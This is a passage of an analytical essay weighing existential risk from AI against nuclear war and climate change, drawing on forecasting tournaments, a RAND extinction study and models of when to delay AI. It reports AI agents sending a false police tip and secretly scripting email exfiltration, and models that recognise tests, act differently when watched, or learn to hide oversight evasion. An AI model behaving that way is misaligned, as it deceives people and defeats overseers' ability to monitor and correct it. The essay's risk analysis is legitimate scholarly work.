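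Other incidents were minor. A smaller Claude model that was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but had never run them. The company suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

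Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the July events as "significant loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and none of these incidents qualifies. OpenAI's eight days come much closer to meeting a United Nations scientific panel's lower threshold, under which people have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system.

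Critics of the industry blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies, and better security would probably have prevented several of them. This does not refute the larger argument, which has always included the premise that people would at some point give a system more access than they should. Once a security lapse creates the opportunity for harm, the system's behaviour determines what happens next.

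None of these cases came close to causing human extinction. The agents appear to have been pursuing test results or assigned tasks, and showed no sign of a lasting plan to take power. In the most serious cases, testers had asked the agents to attack something, so hitting the wrong target was a smaller departure from their instructions than starting an attack during ordinary work would have been. Much of the public evidence comes from the companies' own reports, which makes it hard to tell how common such behaviour is.

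### People who use AI to kill

In the second route, someone who wants mass death has to get useful help from AI, make a weapon and release it, and defences have to fail. The AI system does not have to disobey anyone. Most of the concern is about engineered diseases because, unlike chemical weapons, they can spread from person to person. The table sets out the steps after the decision to attack, with evidence from Bengio and colleagues.

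| Step | Evidence so far | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI provides expert help | An OpenAI model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures | Whether good advice is enough for a novice in a real laboratory |
| AI helps design a new pathogen | A biological AI model generated a heavily modified virus, which infects only bacteria | Whether designs for human diseases would work |
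| Safeguards fail | In one survey, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any | How well the stronger safeguards on general-purpose models hold up |
| Someone makes the weapon | One study found that AI helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon; earlier studies found little or no effect | How far equipment, materials and practical skill still hold people back |
| The disease reaches almost everyone | None | Whether isolated communities would escape |

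In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra protection because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind added safeguards after one of its models triggered an early warning for the same kind of risk. These decisions show that the companies could no longer demonstrate that their models were safe in this respect, but they do not establish that the models were dangerous.

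Better evidence is hard to get. An experiment that tested whether AI helps people build a real biological weapon could break national law or an international treaty, so researchers test whether it helps with harmless procedures and guess how far the results apply to weapons. The studies also become outdated quickly, because each new generation of models may help more than the one tested.

Making AI systems obedient would do little to close this route. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that others would learn from even a perfectly safe system how to build unsafe ones, since AI consists mostly of ideas and the cost of using them keeps falling. He also raises the possibility of a simple recipe for ending humanity that nobody has yet been clever enough to find. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, so this possibility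 is more a reason for caution than evidence of danger.

### RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

A RAND team led by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer examined the final step in 2025. Vermeer describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed.

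**Nuclear war.** The team concluded that an AI system would probably fail to cause human extinction even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would put less material into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

**Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would need some way to reach them too.

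**Climate change.** The team did not think ordinary warming could cause extinction. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but an AI system would have to organise production on that scale without inspectors noticing or governments stopping it.

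The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team considered extinction immensely difficult to bring about and ruled out its happening by accident in these scenarios. But it thought someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to, so the original hypothesis did not fully hold.

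The first of the four requirements may be too strict. A system seeking land and energy for other purposes, or trying to prevent people from switching it off, could have reason to kill them without aiming for extinction. The study also tested only for extinction, so an AI system that took permanent control of the world and left a few million people alive would not have counted. And the team could examine only known dangers, which is a serious limit when the attacker might be much better at science than people are.

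Vermeer rejects shutting AI development down because people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This argument supports counting the benefits, but it doesn't establish how much risk they justify. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues instead that the present course is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction, and urges the United States to build the capability to halt dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements. Both sides accept that extinction is possible, but they disagree about how likely the later steps are and how much uncertainty people should tolerate.

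### Is the rest speculation?

Many sceptics doubt those later steps. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Other sceptics expect AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

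Past predictions of disaster give the sceptics some support. Nielsen, who takes the risk from AI seriously, recalls growing up with confident warnings about overpopulation and acid rain. People often solved these problems in ways few had foreseen, and he thinks pessimists easily mistake not knowing a solution for there being none.

An argument with many steps can also sound more convincing than it should. If each of the five steps in the first route has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole chain has a 33% chance. At 20% for each step, the chance is about 0.03%. The evidence from laboratories and from 2026 makes 20% hard to defend for the first step, but it has very little bearing on the last.

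The usual reply is that a first occurrence cannot have a track record. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and then do better, so waiting for proof would mean waiting too long. This is true, and it applies equally to extinction by nuclear war. But the same reply could defend any imagined disaster, however far-fetched. It shows that the lack of a precedent is weak evidence against the danger, but evidence for the danger has to come from elsewhere. The earlier steps towards a catastrophe can have a track record, and the 2026 incidents have begun to provide one.

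Cappelen and colleagues answer the charge of speculation by turning it round. If AI does not destroy humanity, they argue, at least one of four things must happen:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans such systems
- powerful systems have goals that let people live
- people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

These are also predictions, and each has problems. The field is attracting large amounts of money and talent, a ban would have to hold everywhere, people and AI systems may compete for resources, and oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful.

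This is a fair challenge to anyone certain of survival. However, the authors consider a few thousand years, over which almost any safeguard looks fragile, and they count near-extinction and a severe loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. A sceptic could accept most of their argument and still doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The sceptic also needs only one of the four to come true, and need not know which.

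Nielsen thinks the arguments on both sides are still poor, mainly because the problem is so difficult. He notices that people rarely change their minds about it and tend to follow their first intuition or their friends. Physicists who found time dilation absurd had to accept it once it was measured, but no comparable evidence has yet forced AI researchers to agree.

### How the evidence differs

The three dangers rest on different kinds of evidence, as the table shows.

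| Hazard | What people can observe | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The physics of explosions and smoke, the size of arsenals, two wartime attacks, and crises such as the one over Cuba in 1962 | How often crises would lead to war, how much soot cities would produce, and whether societies would recover |
| Climate change | Decades of measured warming, crop yields, and traces of much hotter periods in the past | How societies would cope with temperatures that no civilisation has experienced |
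| Advanced AI | Test results, the growth of capabilities, and unintended behaviour in existing systems | Whether much more capable systems would behave the same way, escape control and cause a catastrophe |

For all three risks, the evidence is strongest for the first steps in the causal chain and weakest for the last. Physics limits the harm that climate change and nuclear war could do. Researchers know roughly how many warheads exist and how much smoke their use could cause, and they can use those limits to argue that some people would survive. Natural disasters provide further evidence, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped humans out if they had happened today. Nobody can put a similar limit on the harm a superintelligent system could do, because nobody can list the methods it might find. The weaker evidence about AI therefore makes its risk harder to estimate,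 but does not make it smaller.

AI models can also change their behaviour when they are being tested, a problem that climate scientists do not face when they measure carbon dioxide. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now often recognise tests, and that some behave differently when they do. When researchers penalised models for evading oversight, some learned to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. As models get better at recognising tests, developers will learn less from a good result about how a system would behave outside them.

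## What do the published estimates say, and can they be ranked?

All published probabilities that AI, nuclear war or climate change will end a civilisation depend on judgement, because there is no historical frequency from which to calculate them. The two best-known sets of figures come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and a 2022 forecasting tournament. Both rank AI above nuclear war as a threat to humanity's survival, though by very different margins. But the tournament's most skilled forecasters ranked nuclear war first as a potential cause of the death of a tenth of humanity.

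### Ord's figures

For the century after his book came out, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

These are guesses about what will happen, so they allow for the efforts he expects people to make against each danger. He would have given higher figures for a world that carried on as before. The 1 in 10 for AI includes some chance that nobody builds advanced AI this century, so the risk if it is built is higher. If the chance of its being built were 80%, an overall risk of 10% would mean a risk of 12.5% once it was built, and if the chance were 50%, that risk would be 20%. It is also unclear how far "unaligned AI" covers people who deliberately use AI to kill.

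Ord meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. AI would still rank above nuclear war if his AI figure were three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low. The corrected AI figure would be 3.3%, which is 11 times the corrected nuclear figure.

In February 2024 he declined to give new numbers because none had changed much relative to the rounding, but he said which direction each had moved. Climate risk had fallen, for the reasons given earlier. Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn. Since his 2020 figures for the two risks were equal, these changes put nuclear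 war above climate change.

He saw no clear direction in the risk from AI. Companies were racing each other, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He was partly reassured that the new language models were not inherently agents, though he expected people to make agents out of them. Companies have since done so, as the incidents of 2026 show, which weakens that reassurance.

### The tournament of 2022

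The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, debated them in teams, wrote up the arguments and revised their numbers.

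Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

The table gives the medians from the final stage. As before, a catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people left. "Experts" means AI experts in the AI rows and nuclear experts in the nuclear weapons rows.

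| Event and cause | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | Experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe, AI | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
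| Extinction, AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | Experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Extinction, AI | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Their median estimate for extinction from AI (0.38%) is about 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe (2.13%), which suggests they thought roughly one AI catastrophe in six would kill almost everyone. For nuclear weapons the share is under 2%. Several teams noted that a nuclear war would spare remote places such as Pacific islands. An AI system might pursue the survivors, though Hadshar, who summarised the teams' arguments with the institute, reports that many forecasters doubted it would hunt down isolated tribes.

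The ranking can also depend on whether the question covers the next few years or the whole century. Superforecasters rate nuclear weapons as a greater risk than AI on both measures up to 2030. Their estimate for AI overtakes the one for nuclear weapons only for extinction, some time before 2050.

The experts' estimates of risk by 2100 are highest for AI on both measures, but the AI estimates came from about 30 AI experts and the nuclear estimates from only 13 nuclear experts. People who choose to study a danger may worry about it more than most, so comparing the two groups' estimates is weaker evidence than comparing one person's estimates of both risks.

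### The missing figure for climate change

The tournament included questions about temperatures and clean energy, but none about the probability that climate change would cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Superforecasters gave a 0.0043% chance that "non-anthropogenic" risks would cause extinction by 2100, but that category covers natural events such as asteroid impacts, not man-made warming.

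Subtracting superforecasters' estimates for other risks from their total does not give an estimate for climate change. They put the total risk of extinction at 1%, and their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events add up to about 0.47%. The remaining 0.53% would include every other cause as well as climate change, and medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the total.

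One source, *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023), puts all three hazards on the same scale. It reports forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. In July 2023 the forecasts were 41% for AI, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change or geoengineering, and 3% for nanotechnology. These figures assume a catastrophe occurs, so they do not measure how likely one is. They also add up to 109%, when they should total no more than 100% if each catastrophe has a single main cause. Different people answered each question, and the answers did not have to be consistent.

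Metaculus forecasters ranked AI above nuclear war even as a cause of a catastrophe short of extinction, while the superforecasters ranked nuclear war higher. Much of the difference may be due to timing. AI's share was between 20% and 30% in the three years to September 2022, then between 30% and 50% until July 2023, while the nuclear share stayed fairly flat.

### Rankings within and between sources

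Taking each estimate from a different source can produce almost any ranking. For nuclear war, published estimates include 0.005%, from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and 1.58%, from a 2021 extrapolation by Michael Aird. For AI, James Fodor gave 0.0005% and Ord gave 10%. The two AI estimates cover slightly different events and dates, but that explains little of the 20,000-fold difference between them.

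Sources that cover both AI and nuclear war agree more closely on which is the greater risk. The superforecasters' median estimates put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times that from nuclear war. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a similar ratio, with 5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war. In Ord's estimates, the risk from AI is a hundred times as large.

The ranking of the risks may be more reliable than the probabilities themselves, because general pessimism or optimism would shift all of a person's estimates but change the ratios between them much less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. But agreement on the ranking is not independent confirmation of it, because many of the people making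 these estimates read the same books and know one another. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat.

### From centuries to years

The models in later sections use yearly probabilities. If *P* is the chance of an event over *n* years, and the danger is the same every year, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). When *P* is small, *P*/*n* is close enough, so 1 in 1,000 over a century is about 1 in 100,000 a year. For the tournament's forecasts to 2100, *n* is about 78.

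| Estimate for nuclear war or weapons | Stated risk | Years | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.074% | 78 | 1 in 105,000 |
| Nuclear experts, extinction | 0.55% | 78 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 4% | 78 | 1 in 1,900 |

Once converted, Ord's nuclear figure and the superforecasters' extinction figure are almost identical, although Ord's also covers disasters that some people survive but humanity never recovers from. The last row is close to the 1 in 1,800 implied by the forum estimate discussed earlier for a nuclear war followed by a worldwide food shortage. The forum and superforecaster figures are therefore roughly the same for how often such a disaster would happen, but their figures for the yearly risk of extinction differ more than a million-fold, because the forum estimate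 is 6 in a trillion.

The formula does not work for AI if its danger is a transition risk. Spreading Ord's 10% over a century gives about 0.1% a year, but the risk may not be 0.1% in any year. If advanced AI arrived in the tenth year and brought all the danger with it, the risk would be close to zero for nine years and 10% in the tenth.

Annual rates can be estimated from the differences between the tournament medians for successive dates. Superforecasters' rate for nuclear catastrophe is fairly steady, at about 0.06% a year until 2030, 0.07% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.04% a year after that. Their rate for AI catastrophe rises almost thirty-fold, from about 0.001% a year before 2030 to 0.036% a year over the next two decades, and then falls slightly. An average over the whole period would overstate the danger from AI in the 2020s and understate it in the 2030s and 2040s.

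### How accurate were the forecasters?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events or slow trends.

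Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

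The four AI results are thin evidence that the AI experts are also right about extinction, because the results are closely related and predicting a test score is very different from predicting whether people would lose control of a system or fail to recover. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on any of the long-run risks.

Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' figure somewhat. In a survey after the tournament, reported by Hadshar, participants estimated the risk assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So by the superforecasters' own estimates, being wrong about the speed of AI would raise their figure by a factor of about four. The remaining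 gap between the groups must come from disagreement about what happens after advanced AI arrives.

The factor of four could be too high or too low. The second question did not require AI to be the cause of extinction, so some of the increase may come from other dangers. But AI that arrives in the 2020s or 2030s leaves less time to prepare than AI that arrives in 2069, so participants might have given a higher risk if the organisers had asked about an early date.

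### Why discussion did not settle it

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, barely changed either side's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. This could equally explain why the sceptics barely changed their minds.

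A smaller follow-up brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the "concerned" group, all experts, put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower. The participants then looked for questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would do most to change their minds.

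Recent publications can contain old forecasts. The 2025 paper by Karger and colleagues reports predictions that participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Estimates can also depend heavily on the format in which people answer. In the tournament's public survey, people who gave odds, such as 1 in a million, estimated extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to thinking about probability, but the tournament did not test this.

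### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, neither of which reveals much about losing control of a superintelligent system. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that this estimate would reflect today's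 technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. No comparable theory connects present AI systems to a catastrophe.

**Personal judgement** is the only basis left for the estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on a graph.

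They argue that even a good track record, normally a reason to trust someone's judgement, cannot reveal whether that person exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Showing reliably that the first is better would therefore take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

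Those huge totals depend on mixing the rare events with ordinary ones. If both people answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, a few thousand questions would probably be enough. It would be practical to ask that many about power cuts or plane crashes, but skill at predicting those might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an unlimited penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages them to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom has to prove the case. But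 building a dangerous technology also imposes risk on people who have not agreed to it, so the burden of proof may not fall on only one side.

One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is itself a claim about probabilities. If nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident of that either. They propose a sensible test, that a policy should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader wants governments to check also that the policy would be good enough if the risk is high.

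Defenders of forecasting add that refusing to give a number leaves people with words such as "negligible", which may mean 1% to one official and one in a million to another. They also point out that governments have to plan for nuclear escalation even though there are hardly any past cases to learn from.

The tournament's forecasters had that problem too. Some used the "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance no higher than 3/*n*. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that limit is 3.9% a year, or about a 95% chance of one by 2100. The record is therefore consistent with a risk more than twenty times the superforecasters' 4%, so their nuclear estimate also rested mostly on judgement.

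Some forecasters respond to the criticism that their estimates are guesses by showing their steps. In an estimate that Hadshar cites, Joe Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of planning and seeking power by 2070, 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% that some systems will then seek power and do great damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%, and further steps lower the estimated risk of existential catastrophe to 5%. Each probability is still a judgement, but readers can substitute their own. Changing the 40% to 10%, for example, lowers the final estimate to about 1.25%.

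Another reader of the essay raised a harder problem, which is that AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it. But without human activity there would be no AI, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Any forecast of AI risk therefore includes a forecast of how careful people will be, even if it is unstated. Ord's figures include one explicitly, so a government that relaxed its precautions because 10% seemed tolerable would no longer face the risk he estimated.

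### Reporting what nobody knows

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) wants experts to report their ignorance separately. He gives the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which he calls the degree of Belief, and at most four in six, which he calls the Plausibility. The gap between them is due to ignorance, and it would not show in the single estimate of one in three that you might make from the sides you have seen.

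Two experts who both give AI catastrophe a 25% chance could therefore mean very different things. One might have strong evidence, 25% of it pointing to catastrophe and 75% against, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The other might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Her evidence is also split one to three, so she would give the same probability, but her Belief is 0.1% and her Plausibility 99.7%. A government might respond to the first with precautions and to the second with research. But a range from 0.1% to 99.7% can't by itself rank AI against nuclear war.

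RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* of 2024, the inventory of six hazards mentioned earlier, avoids false precision in another way, by comparing the hazards largely without a common scale of probability. Anyone who uses the break-even formula therefore has to supply the missing probabilities by judgement.

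## When is waiting more dangerous than building?

Delaying advanced AI gives researchers time to make it safer, but it also prolongs humanity's exposure to dangers that AI might remove. The simplest models of this trade-off include only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, not cures, wealth or other benefits AI might bring.

### Now or never

Suppose the world must either build advanced AI today or never build it. Let *d* be the background hazard, *H* the number of years under consideration, and *f* the fraction of the hazard that AI removes if it goes well. The total risk without AI is then 1 − exp(−*dH*), and the risk from other hazards once AI is built is 1 − exp(−(1 − *f*)*dH*). Putting these into the earlier break-even formula gives a break-even risk of

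*a* = 1 − exp(−*f d H*).

Ord's figures for nuclear war and climate change give a combined *d* of about 0.002% a year. Over a century, with *f* = 1, the break-even risk is 0.2%. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 50 times as high.

The result changes a great deal if AI would also remove other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds Ord's estimates of 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks to his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Together, the three risks come to about 8.4% over the century.

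| Hazards that AI would reduce | Hazard per year | Break-even, century, *f* = 1 | Break-even, century, *f* = 0.5 | Break-even, 1,000 years, *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and climate change | 0.002% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| The same plus engineered pandemics | 0.036% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 30% |
| The same plus other man-made risks | 0.09% | 8.6% | 4.4% | 59% |

The comparison depends as much on the time horizon as on the hazard. Refusing AI means never building it, so a calculation that stops after a century leaves out the later risks of waiting and favours refusal. But with nuclear war and climate change alone, the break-even risk takes almost 5,300 years to reach 10%, and a forecast that today's hazard will last that long isn't very reliable.

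### Now or later

Most people who oppose building advanced AI today would accept building it at some point. Binder proposed a simple model of when to do so in 2021, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, generalises its central condition. If the world launches superintelligence after *T* years, humanity has to survive the wait, with probability exp(−*dT*), and then the launch, which carries a transition risk *r*(*T*). The model assumes that a successful launch ends all other dangers, so the overall chance of success is

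exp(−*dT*) × (1 − *r*(*T*)).

Suppose safety research lowers the transition risk by a constant proportion *s* each year, the rate of safety progress. One more year of waiting then raises the chance of a successful launch by about *sr*. It also costs about *d*(1 − *r*), since a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which happens when

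*r* = *d* / (*s* + *d*).

The world should wait while the transition risk is above this level and launch once it has fallen that far. If the risk starts at *r*₀, the best wait is ln(*r*₀/*r*) / *s* years.

In Binder's example, the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety progress reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, so the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 1%. His hazard is close to the 0.09% in the last row of the table. If launching AI today would carry a 10% risk, the wait is 23 years. If nuclear war and climate change are the only background hazards, the launch risk has to fall to about 0.02%, which takes about 62 years.

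With the lower hazard, a world that could wait only 30 years would still get nearly all of the benefit of waiting 62. Launching immediately carries a 10% risk. The total risk, including the hazard during the wait, falls to 1.4% with a wait of 20 years, 0.6% with 30 and 0.14% with 62.

The next table varies both inputs. Each cell gives the transition risk at which to launch, then how long to wait if today's risk is 10%.

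| Safety progress per year | Nuclear war and climate change (0.002%) | With engineered pandemics (0.036%) | Binder's hazard (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02%, 62 years | 0.36%, 33 years | 1%, 23 years |
| 2% | 0.1%, 230 years | 1.8%, 87 years | 4.8%, 37 years |
| 1% | 0.2%, 391 years | 3.5%, 106 years | 9.1%, 10 years |
| 0.5% | 0.4%, 645 years | 6.7%, 80 years | Launch now |

Slower safety progress always raises the risk worth accepting, but pessimism about that progress can support either a long delay or none at all. At Binder's hazard, the wait grows from 23 to 37 years as progress slows from 10% to 2%, because the same improvement takes longer. As progress slows further, the wait shrinks to zero, because the improvement no longer makes up for the hazard of waiting.

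Waiting at least briefly is better than building now if *s* × *r*₀/(1 − *r*₀), the rate of safety progress multiplied by the odds of an AI catastrophe today, exceeds *d*. If the AI risk today is 10% and nuclear war and climate change are the only background risks, safety progress of just 0.02% a year is enough to justify some delay.

Even if a breakthrough eventually makes AI perfectly safe, a delay can only be worthwhile up to a certain length. Waiting can at best remove the whole transition risk, so the hazard accumulated during the delay must not exceed that risk. For a 10% transition risk today, the limit is about 105 years at Binder's hazard and 5,300 years at the hazard from nuclear war and climate change alone. If the hazard never falls, then in the model, launching is eventually the better choice however dangerous AI remains, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out.

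### If nuclear war and climate change are too small, what could justify haste?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reaches a similar conclusion with rougher numbers. It starts from guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Nuclear war, climate change and the other state risks add about 0.003 points a year. A year of delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

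The paper suggests that we could delay for 1,000 years without accumulating much danger from these state risks, about 3% in total. But if progress is steady, as the paper assumes, researchers would eliminate the AI risk in 50 years, and the remaining 950 years would add danger for no benefit.

The assumption of steady progress is also doubtful. The paper argues that a growing number of researchers, working on increasingly relevant systems, could offset diminishing returns. But cutting the risk from 2% to 1% may well be harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, since researchers will probably solve the easiest problems first. If the risk instead fell each year by 2% of its remaining level, which is the same initial rate, it would still be about 18% after 50 years. The best wait would then be about 290 years.

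The paper's best argument for building superintelligence soon is that it could help humanity handle synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology, if it arrives before them and goes well. If it comes last, humanity has to survive both of them without its help and then survive superintelligence too.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a delay exposes humanity to the full 8.4% risk before AI arrives. If the AI risk today is 50%, the delay breaks even once safety research has lowered it to about 45%, which takes five years at one percentage point a year. If the AI risk today is 10%, research has to lower it to 1.7%, which takes eight years at the same rate, or almost 18 if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The case for building AI before the other technologies is therefore stronger when AI is already less dangerous.

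According to the paper, reordering still probably wouldn't help, because hurrying AI also leaves less time for safety work. It instead recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If the world could slow synthetic biology along with AI, much of the danger of waiting would disappear. That would be difficult, since it requires restraint in several fields at once.

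### The argument that nuclear danger justifies speed

By contrast, Macias (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* that, given the existence of nuclear weapons, AI reduces existential risk on net, and that "accelerationism is the only prudent strategy".

His first reason is that other crises can lead to nuclear war. A financial collapse or a border dispute cannot end civilisation on its own, but it can start a war that turns nuclear. He sees two ways to avoid this. One is gradual pacification, as countries grow richer, trade more and gain less from conquest. He believed in it for much of his life, but the return to one-man rule in China and Russia's invasion of Ukraine convinced him that human institutions fail too often to keep a world with nuclear weapons safe. The other is technology, above all a superhuman intelligence that could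 propose better political solutions than people can and would have no national loyalties.

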